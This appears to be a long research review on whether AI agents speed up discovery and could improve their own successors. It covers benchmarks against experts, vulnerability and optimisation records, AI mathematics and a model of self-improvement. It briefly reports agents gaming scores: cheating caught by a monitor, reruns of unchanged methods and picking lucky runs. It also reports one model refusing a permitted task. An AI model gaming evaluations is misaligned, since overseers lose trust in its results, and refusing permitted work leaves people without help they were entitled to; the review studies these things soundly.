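After a search, an agent rewrites the policy several times and tests each version on the recorded trees. These tests take little compute because the trees already contain the result of every attempt. The version with the best balance of quality and compute use runs the next real search, which adds another tree to the record. The model and evaluator stay the same throughout.

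Zheng and colleagues compared the learned policy with one that never changed. On two tasks that involved speeding up low-level code, the fixed policy needed 1.8 and 2.4 times as many attempts to reach similar results. On two others, the learned policy produced code that ran 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast for a similar budget. So learning mainly made the search faster in some cases, and in others it also led to better code.

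The results elsewhere were mixed. On three mathematics tasks, the learned policy did better on one, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. In a statistics task using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cut the code's average running time by 18% with 317 attempts instead of 550. The whole gain came from one of six datasets, and the code was slower on the other five. Dream-RSI also raised a harness's score on a set of computer tasks from 72% to 81%, but it did not compare that result with a fixed policy because doing so would have cost over $100,000.

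Replaying old searches can show that a policy should have followed a recorded branch sooner, but it can't show what an untried branch would have produced, so new discoveries still have to come from real searches.

### Can agents find what they have no concept for?

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that better search is not enough for open-ended discovery. People usually give an AI system its concepts, the kinds of solution it may consider and the test of success. The paper calls these the system's representation, and the system searches within it. The paper argues that many of the greatest advances, such as the concepts of number and entropy, changed the representation itself.

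They propose two conditions for a useful new concept. The first is that it saves more than it costs across a family of tasks:

length of its definition + total length of solutions using it < total length of solutions without it

If a definition takes 50 lines and shortens each of 20 programs by 10 lines, it saves 150 lines overall. The second condition is that the concept makes some tasks solvable that previously couldn't be solved within the search budget. Cao and Yang count an unsolved task as infinitely long, so the first condition is informative only for tasks solvable both with and without the concept.

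A missing building block can add a lot of work. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to an Erdős problem. A version for the proof checker Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the 18-page solution could cite.

Cao and Yang add that an evaluator may not recognise a good new concept. An agent that keeps only immediate gains will discard a concept whose benefits appear only after other work builds on it. They suggest letting groups of agents preserve ideas that look useless for now. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* suggests requiring an agent to try an entirely new mechanism at regular intervals, even if it seems unlikely to work, but bases this on a single research run.

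An agent that writes code can express any algorithm, including a training rule nobody has thought of, so the argument is too strong if it means that agents cannot express new ideas. But an agent may take too long to find such an idea using the concepts it already has. Cao and Yang's conditions depend on a search budget, so a better model or more money could move this limit.

A surprising result does not by itself show that agents find more. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents designed systems to detect car collisions in video. The agents found a combination of components that Li says no human had proposed, and they were ahead of random search after 50 experiments. But people had supplied all the components, which allowed 108,000 possible combinations.

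DreamCoder, an earlier program-writing system, comes closer to a counterexample. It turns pieces of code that recur in its solutions into reusable functions, then uses them to solve later tasks. Cao and Yang count this as concept-building, but only within narrow limits, because people chose the programming language, the tasks and the evaluator. AgentDiscover has a looser equivalent in a second agent that reads past sessions and writes guidance for later ones. A new agent beat the previous best result within two attempts in 73% of cases with that guidance, and in 33% without it. The guidance made the search faster, but the experiment did not test whether it let agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't.

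Stronger evidence against Cao and Yang would be an agent that invents a concept on its own and finds uses for it beyond the original task. Researchers could then give the concept to one group of agents and withhold it from another with the same model and budget. If only the first group could solve certain new problems, the agents would have expanded the range of problems they can solve.

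## How do agents compare with human experts on the same research problem?

The apple-picking model predicts that agents will beat human experts on small budgets and lose to them on large ones. Researchers can test this by giving both the same problem and recording their scores as the budget grows. RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024), an early test of this kind, has seven machine-learning engineering problems, each with an automatic score and a time limit. According to METR, agents did better than the experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. PaperBench, a 2025 test, showed the same pattern.

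RE-Bench tested agents built on 2024 models, so its crossing point is a poor guide to current agents. Several 2026 studies compare newer models with experts, and their results depend heavily on the kind of research tested.

### Choosing which experiments to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated choosing experiments from coding them. A Researcher, either a human expert or one of 20 models, described each experiment in words. A Coder agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it on a single GPU and reported the result. Each attempt had 40 hours of GPU time, spread over at most 120 hours.

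The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and keep them secret, so models could not have learned the answers in training. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the field before they started. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt became the human baseline.

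The main measure is a ratio of GPU time. If an expert took all 40 hours to reach their final score and a model passed it after 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes the result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

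The multiplier is mainly evidence of how fast agents search. The final score, regardless of how long it took, is closer to a measure of how good a solution they can reach, and it has grown more slowly. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts doubled about every 15 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. These rates are not directly comparable because, when returns diminish, even a large saving in time may raise the score only slightly. Forty hours is also too short to show where an agent would get stuck. In 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs, the solution was still improving after 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

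Experts still did some things better. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 final submissions by whether each one tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented a new one. None invented a new part, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The human submissions had no inventions either, as 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined parts and 8% modified a part. TasteVal therefore cannot show whether humans reach deep ideas that agents miss.

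### Many attempts against a single idea

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with human researchers who had only one try. The problems were ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves contrary to what people want, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Public benchmarks can already measure all ten.

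For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A separate check disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

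The human baseline was 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also had more chances to win, with roughly 150 scored methods per failure compared with about four human ideas. If every method had been equally likely to be the best, whoever proposed it, the agents would still have won on all seven failures about four times out of five. Agents whose individual ideas are no better than a researcher's could therefore produce this result by testing many more of them. This advantage in search rate is also cheap, since each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers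 earned $150 an hour.

Starting from a researcher's idea did not help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 further runs that began this way as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same literature, so this shows that agents with a fast test did not need a person to pick the starting point, but not that human ideas are worthless.

The agents' own ideas were narrow. 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, scores stayed level or rose. But in a broader audit of the model's behaviour, the novel method did much better on one failure and worse on another.

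A further experiment came closer to one generation of models improving the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. This shows that a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger successor, although people had chosen the ten failures and the audit used to measure them.

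### Why the starting point matters

TasteVal sums up an agent's advantage in one number, but that number depends on the budget, the target score and the starting point. METR's July 2026 note on measuring agents treats the score as a function of spending, with one curve for the agent and one for humans. Different metrics use these curves differently.

A time horizon normally counts only whether an agent passes or fails each task. The note describes a continuous version that converts the agent's actual score into human time. If an agent with a fixed budget reaches a score that would take a human 30 hours, its result is worth 30 hours. Another metric compares costs:

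cost ratio = human spending to reach a score / agent spending to reach the same score

TasteVal's multiplier is a version of this ratio that counts only GPU time. The ratio is the same at every score only if one curve is a stretched copy of the other. In the earlier apple-picking example, where agents can reach 60% of improvements and search ten times as fast, they find the first 10% of improvements 5.8 times as fast as humans and the first 59% only 2.2 times as fast, and they never reach 61%. An agent's multiplier over 40 hours may therefore be a poor predictor of its multiplier over a year of research.

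The choice of starting point can mislead even more. Suppose an agent starts from a simple baseline and reaches a score that takes a human expert 40 hours. The expert may have spent much of that time applying known methods, which an agent can do quickly. Engineers have already applied those methods to a company's best training code, so the next gain has to come from something else. METR similarly warns that agents may solve textbook problems well without being able to improve heavily optimised algorithms.

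The table shows this in numbers for the apple-picking example. In each row, an agent spends 2.6 units from a different starting point. The last column shows how much humans would have to spend to make the same progress from that point.

| Earlier work on the problem | Remaining before the run | Remaining after | Human spending for the same progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 8.1 |
| Humans spent 10 units, picking at all heights | 37% | 16% | 8.1 |
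| Humans took half the low improvements and no high ones | 70% | 42% | 5.1 |
| Agents spent 2.6 units | 44% | 40% | 1.0 |

The same agent run replaces 8.1 units of human work on an untouched problem but only 1 unit on a problem an agent has already worked on. Past human work reduces what an agent can add only if humans made the easy improvements first. The last row most closely matches the situation of an AI company that already uses agents on its training code.

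METR's NanoGPT test started from a record training time of about 86 seconds, which contributors had already worked hard to reach. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them, because the agents had only picked out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but METR calls these improvements modest and estimates that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

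### Judging ideas before testing them

In the comparisons so far, agents worked on problems that someone else had chosen, and they could test an idea and see its score. *rTaste* (2026) points out that someone else chose the problems in TasteVal and several similar tests. Researchers also have to decide, before they have any results, which projects deserve months of work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as human researchers, using 92 pairs of proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals. Claude Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's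 score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way.

The human figure is high partly because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague, and where the two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

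Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, much closer to the researchers' score.

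*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what the same fields published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests that the models' unusual ideas were mostly weak, although the experts only judged how likely the ideas were to work and did not test them.

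### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research questions with no score to improve. In each "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data that differ from what it was built to handle.

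For each of two research questions, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for GPUs to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering almost entirely without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU set-ups. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable, and both reviewers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals for detecting unusual data, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

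The agents' papers still fell short after useful criticism. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and still ran experiments too small to settle the question.

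The study used a small sample of two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The original authors had months for their research, and no human expert attempted the questions in six days. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of a professional standard, but not that an expert would have met it in the same time. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result.

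### Is the gap in reach, judgement or measurement?

Agents do best when a computer can score each attempt quickly and cheaply. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the score on four of their tasks. The models knew a hidden test existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores. Still, the models kept all their knowledge and ideas when the score was hidden, so any loss came from having to judge their own progress.

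The shadow evaluations also suggest that judgement is part of the problem, because the agents thought of several promising approaches but dropped them after poor tests. In the apple-picking model, this would look the same as limited reach, because an improvement that an agent wrongly rejects stays on the tree. An agent's reach λ therefore depends on its evaluator as well as its underlying model, and a better way of checking ideas could raise λ without a change to the underlying model.

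Some of the gap may also come from how each study measures success. Automatic scoring suits agents because they can make hundreds of attempts, and it sometimes rewards luck. In the alignment study, a monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Expert graders may favour work that resembles what they would have done. None of these studies gave agents and humans the same open question and budget and then had experts grade the results without knowing who wrote them.

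Open-ended research lacks a score, which AI reviewers might eventually provide. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to fast progress, because developers could use its verdicts to train agents. Their own AI reviewer correctly rejected both papers, but both were bad, so it is unknown whether it would have recognised a good one.

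## Has the public rate of discovery risen since agents joined the search?

The comparisons with experts cover a handful of problems over a few days each. If agents are adding much to the search for improvements, public records of discovery should show it too. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR plotted every series of dated discoveries they could find and looked for changes in slope, taking January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might become visible.

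With this method, a series will rise whether agents make discoveries alone or help people work faster, even if nobody credits the AI. However, the method cannot separate these causes. Cunningham and Rush also warn that some mistakes probably remain because agents collected and analysed the data.

Researchers found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities has accelerated sharply. Discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated too, though this is hard to measure, and they found no clear acceleration in optimisation. The optimisation result matters most for recursive self-improvement, because much of AI research consists of making training code faster or more efficient.

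### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. The table shows four of METR's counts. The fourth column is calculated as if each project keeps up its 2026 pace for the whole year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 11 times | 18 confirmed, 9 possible |
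| cURL, which transfers files | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

Finds labelled as AI account for only part of the rise. Without the 27 confirmed or possible AI finds, OpenSSL would still have 12 vulnerabilities in 2026, twice its total for 2025. Some people may be using AI without saying so, and others may be searching harder with older methods because they fear attackers who use AI.

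The counts also overstate how much the discoveries matter. In cURL, 12 of the 15 AI-marked vulnerabilities were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across METR's sources, the number of serious vulnerabilities generally rose less than the number of minor ones. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have targeted rose 10% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while the total rose 45%. That gap may narrow, because attackers often exploit a flaw months after its disclosure.

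Old software contains a stock of undiscovered flaws. If agents could find only a fixed set of them, the rate of discovery would start high and then fall. It showed no sign of falling by November. METR found that the 2026 count in the main US database had matched the total for all of 2025 by early August. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 figure. If the two counts are comparable, more flaws were recorded in just over three months after early August than in the seven months before. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, which is more than it fixed in all of 2025.

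The continued rise doesn't rule out a limit on what any one model can find, because developers released better models during those months and programmers kept writing new code with new flaws.

### Seven optimisation series

METR also collected seven long-running records of progress in algorithms.

| Series | What counts as progress | Recent pace | Visible AI contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | Less time to train a small language model | Regular records since September 2025 | Five records |
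| CIFAR-10 | Less time to train an image classifier | An AI system cut the record by 23% | The newest acknowledged record |
| Hutter Prize | A smaller compressed copy of Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi | Faster software for planning problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | None credited |
| MIPLIB | Better solutions to a library of planning problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
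| Stockfish | A stronger chess program on the same hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One patch that made it 0.6% faster |
| Matrix multiplication | A lower proved exponent for the work needed as matrices grow | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | None |

In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants race to train a program on a single chip to classify small images with 94% accuracy. A system from the company Hiverge cut the record from 2.59 seconds to about 2. That was a large improvement, but METR did not find it outstanding by the contest's historical standards. The organisers have not acknowledged a later claim of 1.83 seconds, which may depend on exploiting the rules.

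METR calls the lack of a clear acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", because agents have had well-documented successes at optimisation. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly generates and tests changes to code, made an important routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. It also found a better way to schedule work across Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried with TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem. According to Cunningham and Shetty, one of the records was for a routine used by the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which ran more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task thought the approach resembled the best human work, "but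 executed better".

A large gain on one routine can be a small gain for AI research as a whole. The 23% speedup reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the routine had accounted for about a twentieth of it. The changes that Karpathy's AutoResearch agent kept also brought small gains, about 0.6% each. Most adjusted existing settings, and a few only changed the random numbers at the start of training. Karpathy said the gains were real and that he had not found them by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

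Gains like these would hardly affect a slope fitted to years of human progress. The static apple-picking model predicts a jump with each new agent rather than a lasting change in slope, and METR's method could easily miss a jump of a few percent.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has the most detailed history of human and agent contributions. Contestants train a model with 124 million adjustable numbers on eight H100 chips, and the clock stops when the model's prediction error on unseen web text falls to a fixed level. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. The history includes the code for every record but omits failed ideas.

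When METR sorted these records by originality, the Muon training rule was the clearest breakthrough. It saved 21%, but some shallow changes saved more. For example, one contributor saved 30% by switching to a newly released software library.

Shallow and moderate changes account for a speedup of about 21 times, and deeper ideas for a further factor of only about 1.5. Contributors got a factor of 6.7 from techniques they imported directly, 3.0 from techniques they adapted and 1.6 from ideas they invented. Ready-made techniques then began to run short. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

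The first four records set by agents came late in the contest, when fewer ready-made techniques were left. One came from replacing slow code with faster library calls, and another from combining two operations to reduce memory traffic. The four records each cut training time by 0.5% to 1.3%, and by about 4% together, according to the times in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

Those steps were much smaller than Muon's, but human steps had also become small by then. From the first agent record to the fourth, 41 records reduced the time from 159 to 90 seconds, an average of 1.4% each. The agents' four averaged about 1%, so their contribution was small mainly because they set few records. Each agent record also had a human co-contributor, and nobody has published how much that person directed the work or how many attempts failed.

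By August, METR had counted five records attributed to AI. It noted that the contest had sped up in September 2025 after a slow start to the year, and that contributors who did not credit AI may have used it. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* describes a larger improvement by an agent, an automated system from the company Recursive that cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds (2.8%). Brunborg's list of records has no 77.5-second entry.

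### What agents try when they need a new idea

A separate track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds. It fixes the model and data, so contestants can change only the training rule and related settings. In May, Prime Intellect used agents to beat that track's human baseline, largely by combining and tuning methods that human contestants had just published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, the agents produced many proposals, but none improved on the baseline.

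Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting more than a week. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up public ideas. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best run, by Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between that recipe and the human record. No run produced a fundamentally new method.

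Almost all the models produced the same good ideas, but the stronger ones were better at testing them. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one noisy result or mistook their own coding errors for evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. Agents can therefore get past some of the shallow valleys in the apple-picking model's landscape, where any change made alone looks like a mistake.

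The task may partly explain the lack of novelty. This track gives agents a narrow set of things to change and rewards small, measurable gains. Prime Intellect says it cannot tell whether the cause is the contest or a real limit on the models. The human contestants also had months and many more people to produce new ideas.

### Two very large steps

The record time in the main contest then fell abruptly, from 67.6 seconds to 39.9 and then to 6.7. These are the last two entries on Brunborg's list, which runs to 28 October 2026. The first combined many changes, including arithmetic that needs less compute and a large table of common word sequences. According to Brunborg, the second alone cut the time by 83%, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined.

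Brunborg noticed that the computer's ordinary processors were mostly idle while the AI chips trained the model. He used the idle processors to build a table from 37 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The table records which token tends to follow each short sequence. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps because a small model does not easily learn phrases that appear only a few times in training, and the table already contains many of them.

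With these two steps included, the NanoGPT series does show an acceleration. Brunborg's list gives times and techniques, so it doesn't establish how much AI contributed to either step. METR's agents had made only modest gains on the same contest, so if people had the main ideas, the jump is evidence that humans still find improvements that agents miss. If agents had the ideas, it would be the strongest public example of agents finding improvements that people miss.

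Either way, a long run of 1% improvements did not mean that the stock of ideas was nearly exhausted. After nearly 100 records in the contest, one remaining idea produced a larger gain than the previous 21 months of work. That is hard to fit into a model in which returns shrink smoothly, but easier to explain if some large improvements lie far from current methods.

The step may be less useful outside the contest. Large models are trained on far more text and can store more of it, so a table of common phrases may help them less. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by METR, found that the biggest gains in AI efficiency came from innovations that help more as models grow. Muon met that criterion when companies adopted it for models thousands of times larger.

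### Mathematics in 2026

Early in the year, Terence Tao described AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" that Paul Erdős left behind. AI had helped solve about 50 of them, and about 600 remained. Tao expected the next big advance in models to add "a few more".

For a longer baseline, METR used lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve any of them. By August, AI had helped settle three problems from five such lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to it. The other two came from Ben Green's list of 100 problems, of which just under two a year had previously been solved. On a list of 78 geometry problems, AI had solved none, and the recent pace of solutions was slower than before 2010.

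METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, because the lists are short and solutions are rare. The Erdős list is longer, but its dates are unreliable, and its solution rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR could not explain. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but this is also limited evidence because a paper does not necessarily contain a discovery.

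The acceleration became much clearer in the autumn. In August, METR counted six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, and AI has since solved two of them. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

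Also in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a table of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

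People do not always supply the mathematical ideas in such work. METR quotes Anthropic's account of its Riemann result, which says that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR notes that expertise can still contribute through the choice of problem, the model's training and the checking of the proof.

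### How much of mathematics can agents reach?

Famous solutions show how hard a problem an agent can solve, but measuring the share of problems it can solve requires reports of its failures too. OpenAI's October release comes close to providing this information. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had produced solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

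The share of complete solutions must be lower, since the 372 include partial progress. But the search used only one prompt per problem, and repeated runs can raise coverage several times over. The October figure is therefore closer to a measure of what one attempt finds than to an estimate of what many attempts could find.

The 9% is also not comparable with the share of Erdős problems that AI had helped solve by early 2026, about 50 out of roughly 650. The two shares are similar, but the earlier one combined the work of many people and models over many months, on different problems.

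The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that AI would solve about 99% of the field's current questions by the end of the year. The October result was far below that. If humans and agents found the same problems hard, a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis should have had little trouble with most of a list of 4,000. This suggests that a problem's fame is a poor guide to how hard agents will find it, though the comparison is imperfect because the systems and budgets differed.

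These results are hard to reconcile with a ceiling that stays fixed across generations of agents, but they are compatible with each generation having its own ceiling, which rises when a better model arrives. In the apple-picking example, a second identical agent run removes only 4 points of the stock. If a new model raises the agents' reach from 60% to 80% between the two runs, the second removes 23 points. Someone who had measured only the first generation would have expected the search to be almost over.

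Agents did not necessarily cause the rise in reach. People at AI companies designed much of the training behind the newer models, and those companies also spent far more on some problems than anyone had before. In addition, a proof about prime numbers makes the next agent a better mathematician only if developers train that agent on the proof or the methods behind it.

### Why did some fields speed up more than others?

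METR offers four candidate explanations: spending, difficulty, disclosure and data quality. They predict different things, so better evidence could separate them.

Spending on vulnerability research has been very large. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing flaws. METR's NanoGPT estimates imply that halving the training time from 3 minutes to 1.5 took about 1,100 hours of human work, worth roughly $170,000. Anthropic's offer is about 600 times as large. If spending explains the difference, a much larger agent budget should visibly speed up optimisation too. Prime Intellect's 14,000 hours of chip time in May were a modest start, and the AI researcher Jerry Tworek has already remarked that the tokens used on NanoGPT had "not much coming out of it yet".

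Some fields may suit agents better than others. A new vulnerability counts regardless of how many have already been found, whereas a speedrun entry counts only if it beats every earlier one. Agents looking for vulnerabilities can also spread across thousands of programs, while everyone in a speedrun contest works on the same code. Researchers could measure difficulty by giving the same model equal budgets in several fields and comparing its costs with what humans would have spent on the same results. If extra training on optimisation problems then closed the gap between fields, the cause would be the models' training rather than the nature of the task.

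Secrecy could plausibly explain a flat public record in training methods, because AI companies have reason to hide their best ones. Companies also limit what outsiders can do with their agents. For example, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 describes measures that make the model less effective at some work on building frontier language models. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the flat records in chess programming or the theory of matrix multiplication, where an AI company would gain little by hiding a result. Later publications, or outside audits of companies' training code, could show how much is missing from the public record.

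Poor data could hide an acceleration, and some of METR's series could hardly have shown one by August. Gurobi publishes one speed figure a year, and its latest was for 2025. The Hutter Prize had not had a new record since 2023. Stockfish is a much better test, because volunteers keep changing the program and a third party measures every development version against the same opponent on the same machine. Its rate of improvement has not risen. Without a record of how much agent time has gone into Stockfish, though, we can't tell whether agents are bad at improving it or few people have tried using them. A well-funded attempt to improve Stockfish with agents would settle this if it published its cost per rating point for comparison with the cost of human work.

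## When does each generation of agents improve the next by enough to keep going?

In the dynamic version of the apple-picking model, the robot eats the apples it picks and grows taller. The apples are improvements to AI systems. Each generation of agents finds improvements that go into the next generation, which can then find harder ones. Cunningham and Shetty call this version "just a proof of concept" and do not fit it to data, but it shows which quantities determine whether self-improvement continues.

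### The model

Let λ be the agents' reach, on a scale where human reach is 1. F(λ) is the share of improvements at or below height λ, counting everything that humans could find as 1. Each generation of agents picks everything within its reach. Humans have also picked a share h of the improvements between the agents' reach and their own. The total picked so far is

a = F(λ) + h(1 − F(λ))

and the next generation's reach is

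λ' = β·max(0, a − ā)

Here ā is the minimum stock of improvements that a useful agent requires, and β is the gain in reach from each improvement beyond that minimum. Humans do all the picking until a useful agent exists, so the loop cannot start until h exceeds ā.

Real agents do not make every improvement within their reach, but Cunningham and Shetty argue that companies will keep paying for agents until the returns are low. In the earlier static example, the best plan left out only about 7% of the reachable improvements.

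### From one step to the next

Suppose the agents' reach rises by a small step. The newly reachable strip of the tree contains f(λ) × step improvements, where f(λ) is the density of improvements at that height. Humans have already picked a share h of them, so the agents add only (1−h)·f(λ) × step. Each addition raises the next generation's reach by β, which gives

next step = β(1−h)f(λ) × this step

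The multiplier is β(1−h)f(λ). Each generation gains more reach than the one before if the multiplier is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

Cunningham and Shetty state the condition for a self-sustaining loop as βf(λ) > 1, without the factor (1−h). The omission makes no difference where humans have picked nothing (h = 0), which is also the case once agents pass human height. Otherwise it makes the condition too easy to meet. Suppose improvements lie evenly at all heights (f = 1), β is 1.6 and humans have picked half of what is above the agents (h = 0.5). The published formula gives a multiplier of 1.6, enough to sustain the loop, but the real multiplier is 0.8, so each step is a fifth smaller than the last.

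The factor (1−h) appears because the current agents already benefit from the improvements humans have found. When agents become able to find one of these improvements themselves, the next generation gains nothing new from it.

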